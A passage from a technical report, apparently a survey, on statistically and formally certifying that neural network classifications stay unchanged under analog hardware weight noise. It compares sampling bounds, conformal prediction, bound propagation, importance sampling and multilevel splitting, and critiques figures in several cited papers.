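The figures for small noise are harder to believe. At radius 0.01, PROVEN's bound implies that 99.9% of margins exceed 68.87 on average, but in another run the smallest of 101 sampled margins averaged 37.12. If both methods had used the same images and rivals, all 101 samples would exceed PROVEN's bound about nine times in ten. The two runs may have used different random rivals, or scores on different scales. The result at large noise looks safer because it depends mainly on the sign of the bound.

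### When the program reduces to counting

In the comparison with PROVEN, the candidate regions were half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Anderson and Sojoudi show that the program then has a simple solution. The smallest margin in a half-space is minus infinity unless its boundary is parallel to the decision boundary, so the only thing left to choose is how far from the decision boundary to put it. The program becomes

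maximize r subject to mⱼ ≥ r for j = 1, …, n

where mⱼ is the margin in sample j. The answer is the smallest sampled margin.

The exact bound for one free parameter is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which also follows directly. Suppose the margin has a continuous distribution, and let r* be the level it falls below with probability ε. The smallest sampled margin is too high only if all n samples lie above r*, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a fixed network and input, the program therefore certifies a decision exactly when counting does.

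The technical report includes a comparison with a 2004 method by Zakrzewski, which certifies a network if no sample is unsafe. The two methods certified the same percentage of images for all four digit networks, at every noise radius and risk level. Zakrzewski's Bayesian derivation assumes that, before sampling, the change probability is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. After n samples without a change, the probability that it exceeds ε is then (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹. Unlike β, this is the probability that a particular certificate is false, but it is only as credible as the assumption that all values were equally likely before sampling.

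Anderson and Sojoudi point out that their method also returns the size of the guaranteed margin, whereas Zakrzewski's gives only yes or no. However, anyone who has computed the margins to count the negative ones can also look up the smallest.

One way to certify a decision among ten classes is to split ε and β over the nine rivals and draw separate samples for each. Even with the exact binomial rule, this would take about 42,000 samples for ε = 1% and β = 5%, whereas sampling the margin over the strongest rival would take 299.

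### Choosing a region or a threshold

The scenario approach is worth using when the engineer has something to choose, such as the output region. For instance, to set the range of an analog-to-digital converter, an engineer may want an interval that contains a signal on 99% of devices. The interval has two endpoints to choose, so 473 sampled devices suffice, and the solution runs from the smallest sampled value to the largest.

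The set that covers the sampled outputs must be chosen with the safety requirement in mind, as a small example by Anderson and Sojoudi shows. The outputs of their network fill the upper half of a diamond and are always safe. The smallest circle that covers the sampled outputs extends beyond the safe set, so it cannot certify safety. Their optimization program, which also rewards distance from the unsafe outputs, gives a larger circle that lies within the safe set.

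Sampling can also set a threshold below which the system abstains. For each sampled device, let g be the gap between its two highest scores if the device changes the decision, and zero otherwise. The threshold t is the largest g among the n devices. This is again a program with one free parameter, so if the system answers only when the gap exceeds t, sampling 299 devices gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of all devices will give a changed answer.

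A two-class decision that changes on 5% of devices cannot be certified at ε = 1% unless the system is allowed to abstain. If the margin is normally distributed, the abstention threshold is typically about 1.2 standard deviations of the margin, and the system abstains on about a third of devices.

These bounds apply only to choices that the convex program covers. If an engineer retrained the network until none of the 299 sampled devices changed its decision, the constraints would not be convex in the weights, and d would be in the thousands or millions. The valid procedure is to finish training, freeze the weights and then draw 299 new devices.

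### From random inputs to random weights

All of these experiments add noise to something other than stored weights. The proofs still hold for noisy weights because they use only independent samples of the output. With x fixed, the score vector f(x; W + ξ) is a function of the hardware error ξ, so ξ can replace the noisy input in the original theorem.

Anderson and Sojoudi come close to this case in one experiment, where a neural network controls a system of ten connected nodes and loses links in its graph with probability 0.2. The randomness affects how the controller computes its output, not the state it receives. They drew 581 versions of the damaged graph and certified, at ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁵, that the first node would end in its safe range. When they put a heavy penalty on the size of the region, the certificate failed.

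One refinement of the method is harder to transfer to analog hardware. It runs only the first layers of the network on each sample and replaces the later ones with linear bounds. For networks of up to 25 layers, this cut sampling time by nearly a factor of 100, with little loss in the certified margin. But the linear bounds assume that the later layers have exact weights and receive bounded signals. On analog hardware, the later weights are noisy too, and Gaussian errors are unbounded.

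Some scenario methods also need many more samples as the number of noisy quantities grows. DeepPAC, which Anderson and Sojoudi tested on a small network, uses samples to fit a linear approximation of the margin, with one coefficient per noisy quantity and rival class. Under its sample-size formula, noise on the 784 pixels of a digit image requires about 14 million samples at ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻⁵. Noise on the 262,144 weights of a single crossbar array would require 4.7 billion, while counting needs 11,508 samples in both cases.

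### Many inputs

Each certificate covers one input, and an engineer may want to certify 10,000 inputs. At β = 5% per certificate, the expected number of false certificates can be as high as 500. If β is lowered to 5%/10,000, the union bound guarantees that the probability of any certificate being false is at most 5%. At ε = 1%, this raises n only from 299 to 1,215, and for a million inputs n would be 1,673.

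The same sampled devices can be used for all the inputs, because a union bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If the devices are physical, the engineer can program 1,215 chips and run all 10,000 inputs on each, instead of programming 12 million chips. Without the union bound, the expected number of false certificates is still at most 500 when devices are shared, but the false certificates tend to occur together, because one unrepresentative batch of chips can produce hundreds of them.

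Even if all 10,000 certificates are true, most chips may change at least one decision. If every input has a change probability of 0.135%, the average chip changes 13.5 of the 10,000 decisions. An engineer who needs chips that change no decisions can count a chip as failed if it changes any. Each chip then gives one yes-or-no result, so the test needs 299 chips and no union bound, but few networks would pass it.

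Multiple inputs also make it harder to choose a design, such as one abstention threshold per class. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari, 2012) extends the scenario approach to such programs and reports better solutions with less computation than the standard approach.

### Inputs that nobody has tested

In use, a classifier mostly receives inputs that were not tested beforehand. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use a sample of old inputs to give guarantees for new ones, can set the abstention threshold for a whole stream of images. For example, one can run each of 999 images on a freshly drawn device, compute g as before, and set t to the 990th smallest value. If the next image and device come from the same distributions, the probability that the device changes the decision and the gap exceeds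 t is at most 1%.

That probability is an average over images, so it may not hold for each one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients. They could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for enough older patients to keep the average at 95%. The earlier experiment on loss curvature suggests that hardware noise also affects some images more than others.

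A guarantee that holds for each input, whatever the distribution of the data, would be better but is impossible in general. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that a method achieving such coverage for every distribution must produce prediction intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, except for inputs that recur with positive probability. This is because a new input has usually never occurred before, and without further assumptions its outcomes could differ completely from those of its neighbours.

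Weakening the requirement to 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population hardly helps. An average coverage of 99.5% guarantees this, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than this crude solution.

A guarantee can also be conditional on the calibration data, the sample that sets the threshold. Such a guarantee has a failure probability like β, and *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists several methods that achieve it without assumptions about the distribution. The guarantee applies to the specific threshold computed from that sample, but its ε is still an average over inputs.

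The binomial certificate works for a single input because an engineer can hold the image fixed and redraw the hardware noise as often as necessary. The input then behaves like the recurring inputs that the impossibility theorem exempts. The theorem concerns data in which each new input comes with at most one outcome and no more can be obtained. For example, a doctor cannot treat the same patient 299 times from the same starting point. The certificate also doesn't require the correct label, since it refers to c, which the noise-free network supplies.

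Certifying a decision adds computation at run time. For each new input, the system has to run the noise-free network once and, for ε = 1%, the noisy network 299 times. For programming errors, repeated runs on the deployed chip don't help, so the system needs other chips or a simulation. For read noise, it can repeat the input on its own chip, but that can cancel the energy savings. Based on the energy figures given earlier for Qwen3 0.6B, running a mathematics problem 299 times on ideal memristors would take about 9 joules, six times as much as one run on a graphics processor.

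Certifying an analog answer in this way is also odd, because a system that has just run the noise-free network already has the answer it needs. The method makes more sense in advance, for inputs that will recur or that matter enough to test before deployment. Fragile inputs take few runs to reject, because the test can stop the first time the decision changes. An input whose decision changes with a probability of 10% on each run fails after ten runs on average.

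## Certifying a decision by computing bounds through the network

Counting changed decisions requires no knowledge of the network's internals, but an engineer who knows the weights and the noise model can calculate how far hardware errors can move the scores. One way is to choose a set D of errors that contains the actual error with probability at least 1 − ε, then prove that the margin is positive for every ξ in D. Only an error outside D could then change the decision, so the change probability is at most ε.

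The proof uses no random sample, so it has no failure probability β. Finding the smallest margin over D is difficult because problems of this kind are NP-hard for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative sums with zero. No known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Verification tools therefore compute an enclosure, a region that contains every output the network can produce and usually some it cannot. If c has the highest score everywhere in the enclosure, the decision is stable on every device in D. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the decision may still be stable.

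### Intervals through two layers

The eight-weight network from the first section shows how this works. Its input is (1, 0.5), and its noise-free scores are 0.66 for A and 0.60 for B. Let D contain all errors of at most 0.01 in each weight. The inputs to the first layer are exact, so only the weights are intervals:

h₁ = [0.79, 0.81]·1 + [−0.41, −0.39]·0.5 = [0.585, 0.615]

h₂ = [0.29, 0.31]·1 + [0.59, 0.61]·0.5 = [0.585, 0.615]

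Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. An interval from −0.1 to 0.2 would become one from 0 to 0.2.

In the second layer, the weights and the activations are both uncertain. The smallest and largest values of a product of two intervals always lie at the corners, where each factor is at one of its limits. For the weight 0.9 and the activation h₁, the four corner products are 0.89 × 0.585, 0.89 × 0.615, 0.91 × 0.585 and 0.91 × 0.615, so the product lies between 0.521 and 0.560. Doing the same for the other three weights and adding the results gives

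A = [0.632, 0.689] and B = [0.573, 0.627]

The lowest possible A exceeds the highest possible B by 0.0045, so no device in D changes the decision. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) proves that this four-corner rule gives valid bounds for networks of any size.

The bounds are valid but loose, since the true smallest margin in D is 0.0195. The interval calculation combines an A computed with h₁ = 0.585 and a B computed with h₁ = 0.615, and no single device has both values. Wicker and colleagues also use linear bounds, which avoid this. For a weight w and an activation h with lower limits w_L and h_L,

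w·h ≥ w_L·h + w·h_L − w_L·h_L

because (w − w_L)(h − h_L) cannot be negative. A similar inequality bounds the product from above. These bounds keep h as a variable, so the effects of h₁ on A and B can partly cancel before the calculation takes the minimum. In the example, they give exactly 0.0195. Larger networks also need straight-line bounds on every ReLU whose input could have either sign, and each of these adds some looseness. The cost of linear bounds grows with the square of the number of layers, while the cost of intervals grows in proportion to it.

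Some hardware errors have hard limits, so D can contain every possible value of them. For instance, the controller's tolerance limits programming error. If every weight in the example ends up within 2% of its target, the margin is at least 0.017, so programming error alone cannot change this decision. The certificate covers only the moment of programming, because read noise and drift come later. Read noise also affects the measurement that the controller relies on.

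Gaussian errors are unbounded. If the eight errors are independent with standard deviation s, a box that contains all of them with probability 99% must extend 3.23s on each side. With this box, intervals can certify the decision at ε = 1% for s up to 0.0034, and linear bounds can for s up to 0.0046. The true probability that the decision changes reaches 1% only when s is about 0.017.

### Adding up boxes of weights

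D does not have to be a single box. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, develops its method for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights have a probability distribution that represents the uncertainty left after training. The same mathematics applies to a chip with noisy weights. The paper defines probabilistic safety as the probability that a randomly drawn network gives safe outputs for every input in some region. If the region contains only x, and the safe outputs are those where c has the highest score, this is the probability that the decision doesn't change.

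Suppose H₁, …, H_M are boxes of weights that do not overlap, and bound propagation proves the decision stable throughout each one. Then

P( m(ξ) > 0 ) ≥ P(H₁) + … + P(H_M)

The algorithm draws a weight vector at random, puts a box around it, propagates the box through the network and keeps it if it is safe. For independent Gaussian errors, the probability of each box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. If boxes overlap, the sum of their probabilities must be corrected, because it would otherwise count some devices twice. The bound is valid whichever boxes the random draws produce.

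Boxes in which every network gives an unsafe output set an upper bound on the probability of safety. This bound can prove that a decision is fragile, which a failed worst-case proof cannot do.

In the largest test of this bound, Wicker and colleagues divided the possible encounters between two aircraft into 1.8 million regions and checked 40 networks that recommend turns. They let both the weights and the inputs vary, and report a probability of safety above 0.98 for 74% of the regions and below 0.05 for 21%.

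These percentages are hard to reconcile with the stated settings, which were five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations from its centre. A normally distributed weight falls within 2.5 standard deviations of any fixed value with probability at most 98.8%. The networks had about 5,000 weights, which the method treats as independent, so the probability that all of them fall inside a given box is at most 10⁻²⁷, and five such boxes cannot add up to 98%. To contain 98% of the networks, a single box would have to extend 4.6 standard deviations on each side. The theorem is sound, but these percentages don't follow from it unless the actual boxes were much wider.

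Another problem is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of weights. Splitting each weight's range in two gives 256 boxes for eight weights and 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ for 5,000. The largest network in the 2023 paper, a traffic-sign classifier with 471,000 parameters, needed special training for robustness before any certificate succeeded, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 72%. The paper's certificates concern the average prediction of all the random networks, so they do not bound the probability that one chip gives a different answer.

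### Two parameters for a whole chip

Boxes are more useful when a few parameters affect every weight. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) studied such a case, an analog circuit in which manufacturing conditions shift all the transistors on a chip together. This shift is the shared error Δ_chip in the earlier notation.

The circuit adds currents on a wire, as a crossbar does, but uses ordinary transistors to multiply. A current mirror, a circuit that copies a current, removes negative values and scales the result by a 6-bit weight. More than 50 parameters describe the transistors. The group varied them all at random in a simulation of one neuron and measured how much each contributed to variation in the output. Two parameters of one transistor type, φ₁ and φ₂, accounted for most of the variation.

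The actual value of each weight is then modelled as a cubic polynomial in the two parameters:

w̃ = Σ aₗₘ·φ₁ˡ·φ₂ᵐ + φ₃, with l + m ≤ 3

The term φ₃ covers the remaining variation. Each of the 64 possible weight values needs its own coefficients, because different bits switch on different transistors. Fitting the model took 12 minutes of circuit simulation, and the fitted model can be reused for any network built from the same neuron.

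The group used polynomial zonotopes to propagate the errors. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown factor between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of these factors. φ₁ and φ₂ remain in the formulas from layer to layer, so the calculation takes into account that every weight on a chip has the same φ₁ and φ₂. In one example from Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, polynomial zonotopes certified a decision that ordinary zonotopes could not.

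The calculation was much faster than simulating the circuit. For a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it took 3.4 seconds per image on a home computer, compared with 23 hours for 1,000 circuit simulations on a workstation. For a fully connected digit network, the times were 1.8 seconds and 8 hours.

The group repeated the analysis with φ₁ and φ₂ allowed to vary by one, two and three standard deviations (σ). Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which every device in the set gives the correct answer:

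| Network | Noise-free accuracy | Verified, 1σ | Verified, 2σ | Verified, 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

Each of these ranges corresponds to a risk level ε, the share of devices that fall outside it. If φ₁ and φ₂ are independent and normally distributed, both are within one standard deviation on 0.683² = 47% of devices, within two on 91% and within three on 99.5%, so ε is 53%, 9% and 0.5%. For the two wider ranges, a union bound gives almost the same values without assuming independence. For the convolutional network, 64 of 100 images have a certified correct answer at ε = 9%, but only 28 at ε = 0.5%.

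Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues conclude from the 2σ results that about 95% of circuits are usable and about 5% may be faulty. But 95% is the probability for one parameter, and for two it is 91%. The conclusion also confuses devices with images. For the convolutional network, the 2σ result is that 91% of devices all classify the same 64 images correctly, which does not show that those devices are accurate on the other 36.

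The paper describes convolutional networks as more robust to process variation because they have fewer weights, yet the verified accuracy of its convolutional digit network falls faster than that of the other digit network. The extra layer in the convolutional network may make the bounds looser, or the training run may have been unlucky. One network of each type is too few for a comparison, because certified robustness can vary widely between training runs. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points, but the share of images with a certificate against small input changes had a mean of 54% and a standard deviation of 29 points.

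### Outputs outside the enclosure

For the 3σ set, the enclosure contained an average of 97.77% of simulated outputs for the fully connected digit network, 98.01% for Iris, 99.08% for breast cancer and 99.51% for the convolutional network. If the weight model were exact, the share should be at least 99.5%, and probably higher, since enclosures are too large by design. For the fully connected digit network, about 22 outputs in 1,000 fell outside, compared with about five allowed under the noise model. The paper treats all four figures as what one would expect from a 3σ set.

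Such a gap is unlikely to be chance. It probably arises because the proof applies to the polynomial model and not to the circuit. The cubic formula leaves out part of the effect of φ₁ and φ₂, and it replaces dozens of other parameters with a single term, φ₃. Because φ₃ is the same for every weight, all the leftover errors in the model rise and fall together, whereas in the circuit one weight may be slightly too high while another is too low.

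When an output falls outside the enclosure, the decision may still be unchanged, but the proof no longer guarantees it. An engineer could treat the share of outputs outside the enclosure as the risk and bound it by sampling. If 22 of 1,000 independent simulations give outputs outside, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit at β = 5% is about 3.1%, about six times the nominal 0.5%. But the same simulations would show how many decisions changed, so the enclosure would add nothing for that input. It is more useful for inputs and networks that nobody has simulated, though there the model error has to be taken on trust.

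The risk levels also leave out random noise and device mismatch (the differences between individual transistors on one chip). The group plans to add both in future work.

### Many independent errors

Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues had already studied mismatch separately in *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations*. They multiplied each neuron's output by 1 plus a separate error for that neuron. They then compared zonotopes with decision diagrams, which split the calculation into two cases whenever the input to a ReLU could be positive or negative. The diagrams gave tighter enclosures and certified 63 of 75 Iris inputs, compared with 59 for zonotopes, but the number of cases can double with every neuron. For a digit network with 20 neurons, both methods took less than a second, while the circuit simulations took 45 hours.

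With each neuron's error limited to one standard deviation, the zonotope enclosure for Iris contained 88.7% of the simulated outputs. The network has 11 hidden and output neurons, so if their errors are independent, only 0.683¹¹ = 1.5% of devices have all 11 errors within the limits. The proof therefore supports a risk level of 98.5%, although only 11.3% of the simulated outputs fell outside the enclosure. The simulated figure is lower because an error beyond the limit usually has little effect on the output or is partly cancelled by the other errors.

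This problem gets worse as the number of errors grows. Suppose the vector ξ contains d independent Gaussian errors, each with standard deviation σ, and the linear approximation of the margin from the first section, m(0) + g·ξ, is exact. On a typical device, the noise moves the margin by about σ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. But the length of ξ is close to σ√d on almost every device, so a ball that contains most devices needs a radius of about σ√d. The worst point in that ball lies opposite to g and lowers the margin by about σ√d·‖g‖, which is √d times the typical change.

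At ε = 1%, a decision needs a margin of 2.33σ‖g‖. Using a ball that contains 99% of devices raises this to 3.03σ‖g‖ for two errors, 4.48σ‖g‖ for eight and 514σ‖g‖ for the 262,144 weights of one crossbar array. The ball therefore overstates the required margin by a factor of 1.3 with two shared parameters and about 220 with an array of independent errors. A box overstates it even more. To contain all 262,144 errors with probability 99%, the box must extend 5.5σ on each side, and if all the rates in g are of similar size, its worst corner moves the margin by about 2,800σ‖g‖.

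The loss comes from the shape of the set, because a ball includes devices whose errors all reduce the margin, and such devices almost never occur. For a linear margin, the ideal set is the half-space of errors for which g·ξ is greater than −2.33σ‖g‖, which contains 99% of devices and causes no loss. Using this set amounts to calculating the distribution of the margin itself.

### The distribution of the margin

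The simplest calculation treats the margin as linear. With independent errors of equal spread, its variance is σ²‖g‖², and if the errors are normal,

change probability ≈ Φ( −m(0) / (σ‖g‖) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The backpropagation algorithm used in training computes all the entries of g in a single pass, so the estimate costs little more than running the network once. In the eight-weight network, ‖g‖ is 1.48, and a margin of 0.06 gives a change probability of 1% at σ = 0.017. (Some bounds use only the mean and covariance of the errors and need no normal distribution, but they do not remove the error of the linear approximation.)

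That error can be in either direction. Real margins contain products of errors from successive layers, and the strongest rival class can change. ReLUs add further error. Suppose a hidden unit has a weighted sum of −0.001 without noise, so its output and its contribution to g are both zero. If noise gives the sum a standard deviation of 0.1, the unit becomes active on almost half of all devices, but the linear estimate omits its effect on the scores.

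Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, replace the approximation with a linear function that is never above the margin within a given region. The method was built for noise on the input, so let X be the noisy input and

A·X + b ≤ margin

for every X whose coordinates are each within r of the original input. The probability that the margin is positive is then at least the probability that A·X + b is positive, which is much easier to calculate. Existing worst-case verifiers already produce A and b. Each calculation covers one rival class.

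If the input noise is independent, symmetric and at most r in each coordinate, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P( A·X + b ≤ 0 ) ≤ exp( −μ² / (2r²‖A‖²) )

where μ is the value of the linear function at the noise-free input and must be positive. For a risk of 10⁻⁴, μ has to be at least 4.3r‖A‖. A worst-case proof can require as much as 28r‖A‖ for the 784 pixels of a digit image, so one might expect PROVEN to tolerate up to 6.5 times as much noise.

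The gains were much smaller in practice. On a digit network with two layers of 1,024 units, the certified noise radius rose by 76%, from 0.032 in the worst case to 0.056 at a risk of 10⁻⁴. On the largest networks, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs with five layers of 2,048 units or seven of 1,024, it rose by 16% and 11%. Accepting more risk hardly helps. For the two-layer network, even a risk of 95% raised the radius only from 0.056 to 0.058. The linear bound limits the gains because it loosens rapidly as the region grows, and once μ is negative, no statement about averages can certify the decision. This also explains why PROVEN collapsed at large noise in the comparison with sampling.

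Gaussian noise causes a further difficulty, because it can leave the region where the linear bound is valid. Weng and colleagues choose the noise so that three standard deviations fit within r, and they say that 99.7% of the density lies inside. That figure is correct for one pixel, but with 784 independent pixels the probability that all of them stay inside is only 12%. The paper's Gaussian formulas therefore use an approximation sign and are not a guarantee. A valid bound would add the probability of leaving the region to the risk.

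### From noisy inputs to noisy weights

The same argument works for weights, given a linear lower bound on the margin in terms of the weight errors. The product inequality that Wicker and colleagues use provides one, and their theorem constructs such bounds for whole networks. In the eight-weight network, an engineer could allow a risk of 0.5% that some error leaves the box and 0.5% that the linear lower bound is negative. These are the largest standard deviations of the weight errors at which each method accepts the decision at ε = 1%:

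| Method | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Intervals, with A and B computed separately | 0.0034 |
| Linear bounds, smallest margin in a box | 0.0046 |
| Linear bounds, distribution of the lower bound | 0.013 |
| Linear approximation, no guarantee | 0.017 |

Calculating the distribution nearly triples the noise that the engineer can certify, and the result is still a proof. But the example has only eight weights and no ReLU that could switch off. In a deep network, the bounds on products and ReLUs loosen with every layer. Also, none of the experiments with PROVEN had noisy weights.

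### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

When a linear bound is too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) does this for random inputs. It computes linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output, which give lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe result. If these are inconclusive, it picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and treats each sign as a separate case. The ReLU is exactly linear within each case, so the new bounds are tighter. Adding the probability bounds of the cases gives bounds for the whole problem. The method repeatedly splits the case with the largest gap between its two probability bounds.

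The method chooses a neuron by calculating the probability that the linear bounds leave its sign undecided. For Gaussian inputs, every probability the method needs is the probability that Gaussian variables satisfy linear inequalities. Other distributions may require numerical integration or sampling. If the noise is unbounded, the method works on a set that contains the input with probability 1 − δ, so a rigorous certificate must include δ in its risk.

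Wang and Tsiotras prove that a "true" answer from their method is always correct and that, for ReLU networks, enough splitting will confirm every true statement. They tested the method on digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers and on problems from the 2025 international verification competition. The method outperformed earlier probabilistic verifiers when the input had many dimensions. They also note that the characteristic-function method of Pilipovsky and colleagues assumes independent neurons within each layer and is impractical for deep and wide networks.

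The second part of the proof does not hold for noisy weights. Once the sign of every ReLU is fixed, the output is linear in the input, but it still contains products of weights from different layers. In the eight-weight network, both ReLUs are active throughout the box, so neither needs splitting, yet the certified noise is 0.013 and the true limit is 0.017. Closing that gap would require splitting the ranges of the weights as well, which would again produce too many boxes.

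### Estimates inside the bound

Some methods use sampling for part of the calculation. Pautov and colleagues (2022), in *CC-Cert*, start from the Chernoff bound, which for the margin is

P( m(ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≤ E[ exp(−t·m(ξ)) ] for any t > 0

The bound holds for any network and any noise distribution, provided the expectation is exact. CC-Cert estimates the expectation from samples. It was designed for random transformations of the input, but the bound also applies to weight noise.

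The estimate is least reliable for the stable decisions that an engineer most wants to certify. For the earlier decision with the three-standard-deviation margin, the best choice of t gives a bound of 1.1%, about eight times the true change probability. Half of the expectation comes from the rare devices that change the decision. A sample of 299 devices usually contains none of them, and the estimated bound then averages about 0.56%, half its true value. A certificate based on the estimate therefore needs a failure probability β to allow for the chance that the estimated expectation is too low. Wang and Tsiotras list the work of Pautov and colleagues among the sampling methods, although its formula looks like an analytical bound.

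Marzari's *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* presents PT-LiRPA, which uses samples to estimate the range of values inside the network and then computes linear bounds from these ranges. The estimated ranges are narrower than the guaranteed ones. On standard benchmarks with perturbed inputs, PT-LiRPA certified perturbations up to 3.31 times as large as related methods did. Because an estimated range can be too narrow, the proof is valid only with high confidence, at least 99% in the reported results, and the remaining probability of at most 1% counts toward β rather than ε.

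### Rounding errors in the verifier

Even a method with no sampling can issue false certificates, because its proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. Le and Cao cite a benchmark by Manino and colleagues on which 3% of the verdicts from verification tools were wrong because of floating-point errors. They also report that, in the 2025 verification competition, the same check could give different results on different computers.

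That benchmark targets rounding errors, so 3% is not a typical failure rate. It is also not a value of β, because β describes random draws and a rounding error can recur every time the same program runs. A verifier can guard against these errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which makes it somewhat slower and its bounds somewhat looser. Without this precaution, a lower bound of 10⁻⁹ on the margin is weak evidence that the margin is positive.

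## Very rare changes and the worst device

Counting takes at least about 3/ε devices, so a very small risk level ε requires a very large number of them. Estimating a small change probability p takes even more. Among n devices, the number of changes has a mean of np and a standard deviation of about √(np), so the estimate has a relative error of about 1/√(np). An error of 10% requires np = 100, or n = 100/p. For p = 10⁻⁶, that is 100 million devices.

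Simulating devices doesn't solve the problem, because it can take too long. *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022) reports that simulating 100,000 devices took 15 hours with LeNet and 218 days with VGG-16, a large image classifier. Each device had to classify a whole test set, so testing a single image would take less time.

### Sampling where the decision changes

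Importance sampling draws the errors from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which decision changes are common. It corrects for this by weighting each draw. If π is the density of the noise model and q the density of the proposal, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σⱼ w(ξⱼ)·1[m(ξⱼ) < 0], with w(ξ) = π(ξ)/q(ξ)

The indicator 1[·] is 1 if the margin is negative and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as q is positive wherever the noise can change the decision.

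If the margin is linear in Gaussian errors and its mean is 4.75 standard deviations above zero, the decision changes with a probability of about one in a million. A good proposal for importance sampling moves the centre of the noise to the nearest point where the margin is zero. About half the draws then change the decision, each with a tiny weight, and 540 draws give the accuracy that would take 100 million draws from the original noise.

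A poorly chosen proposal can miss failures. Suppose the engineer aimed the proposal at errors that favour class B, but errors of only three standard deviations in the opposite direction change the decision to class C. The true change probability is then 0.135%. The proposal produces those errors about five times in 10¹⁵ draws, so a sample of 540 contains none. The estimate stays at one in a million, which is 1,350 times too low, and the mistake can't be detected from the sample.

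The proposal's width also matters when there are many errors. If it is 1% too wide for each of the 262,144 weights in a crossbar array, the mean square of the importance weights w is about 10²², compared with 1 for a perfect match. A few draws then dominate any sample of practical size. Importance sampling works better when there are fewer places for a fault to occur. *Thales* (2022) applies it to faults in digital neural network accelerators and tests it on five networks, from LeNet to the object detector YOLOv3.

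### Approaching the failure in steps

Because importance sampling scales poorly, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. For levels L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = 0, the change probability is

P(m < 0) = P(m < L₁) · P(m < L₂ | m < L₁) · … · P(m < 0 | m < L_{K−1})

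Webb and colleagues started with 10,000 random draws and set L₁ so that a tenth of them had margins below it. They discarded the rest and copied the remaining draws at random until there were 10,000 again. To make the copies differ, they applied 1,000 Metropolis–Hastings steps to each. Each step proposes a small random change and accepts or rejects it so that the draws keep following the noise distribution, restricted to margins below L₁. They then set L₂ the same way and repeated the process until the level reached zero.

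Each round multiplies the estimate by a tenth, so the number of network runs grows with the logarithm of 1/p. With these settings, estimating a change probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about 50 million runs, half as many as plain sampling. Estimating one of 10⁻¹² takes about 110 million, compared with 100 trillion for plain sampling.

The experiments added noise to the input. One network had six inputs and predicted whether two cars would collide. Exact verification had shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail. Plain sampling with ten billion draws found no failures for eight of these. Splitting found failures for all 172 and took about three seconds per property instead of three minutes.

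If no failure exists, the levels never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a cut-off, P_min, and return zero. In one experiment the cut-off was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

The method only has to sample the noise and compute the margin, so it also applies to simulated weight errors. But it can't run on physical chips, because nobody can change a chip's errors in thousands of tiny steps. It may also be slow for weight errors. It needed more steps per round for CIFAR-10 photographs than for handwritten digits, which have about a quarter as many inputs, and a crossbar array has 85 times as many weights as a CIFAR-10 photograph has inputs.

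### Estimates and proven bounds

Splitting estimates the probability that the decision changes, but it does not prove an upper bound on that probability. The estimate is unbiased only if every round produces perfect draws, which a limited number of steps cannot ensure. Any failure it finds proves that the decision can change, but an estimate of zero does not prove that it can't.

Importance sampling can give a proven bound if the engineer limits the weights. For example, drawing half the errors from the original noise model keeps every weight at or below 2. If the change probability is above ε, each draw then changes the decision with probability above ε/2, so the engineer can certify the decision at β = 5% after about 6/ε draws without a change, twice as many as with counting.

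No method that relies only on running the network can do much better. Divide the possible errors into 1/ε regions, each with probability ε, and suppose the decision changes in just one of them. Since n runs can test at most n regions, for some position of the bad region the method misses it with probability at least 1 − nε. If the method certifies networks that never change their decision, it will also certify this one whenever it misses the region. Keeping β at 5% therefore takes at least 0.95/ε runs, and counting takes 3/ε. Splitting is faster because it assumes that the margin falls gradually towards a failure. This assumption is usually reasonable, but nobody has proved it for large networks. The verified sets of the previous section avoid this limit because they use the network's weights directly.

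### How often and how large

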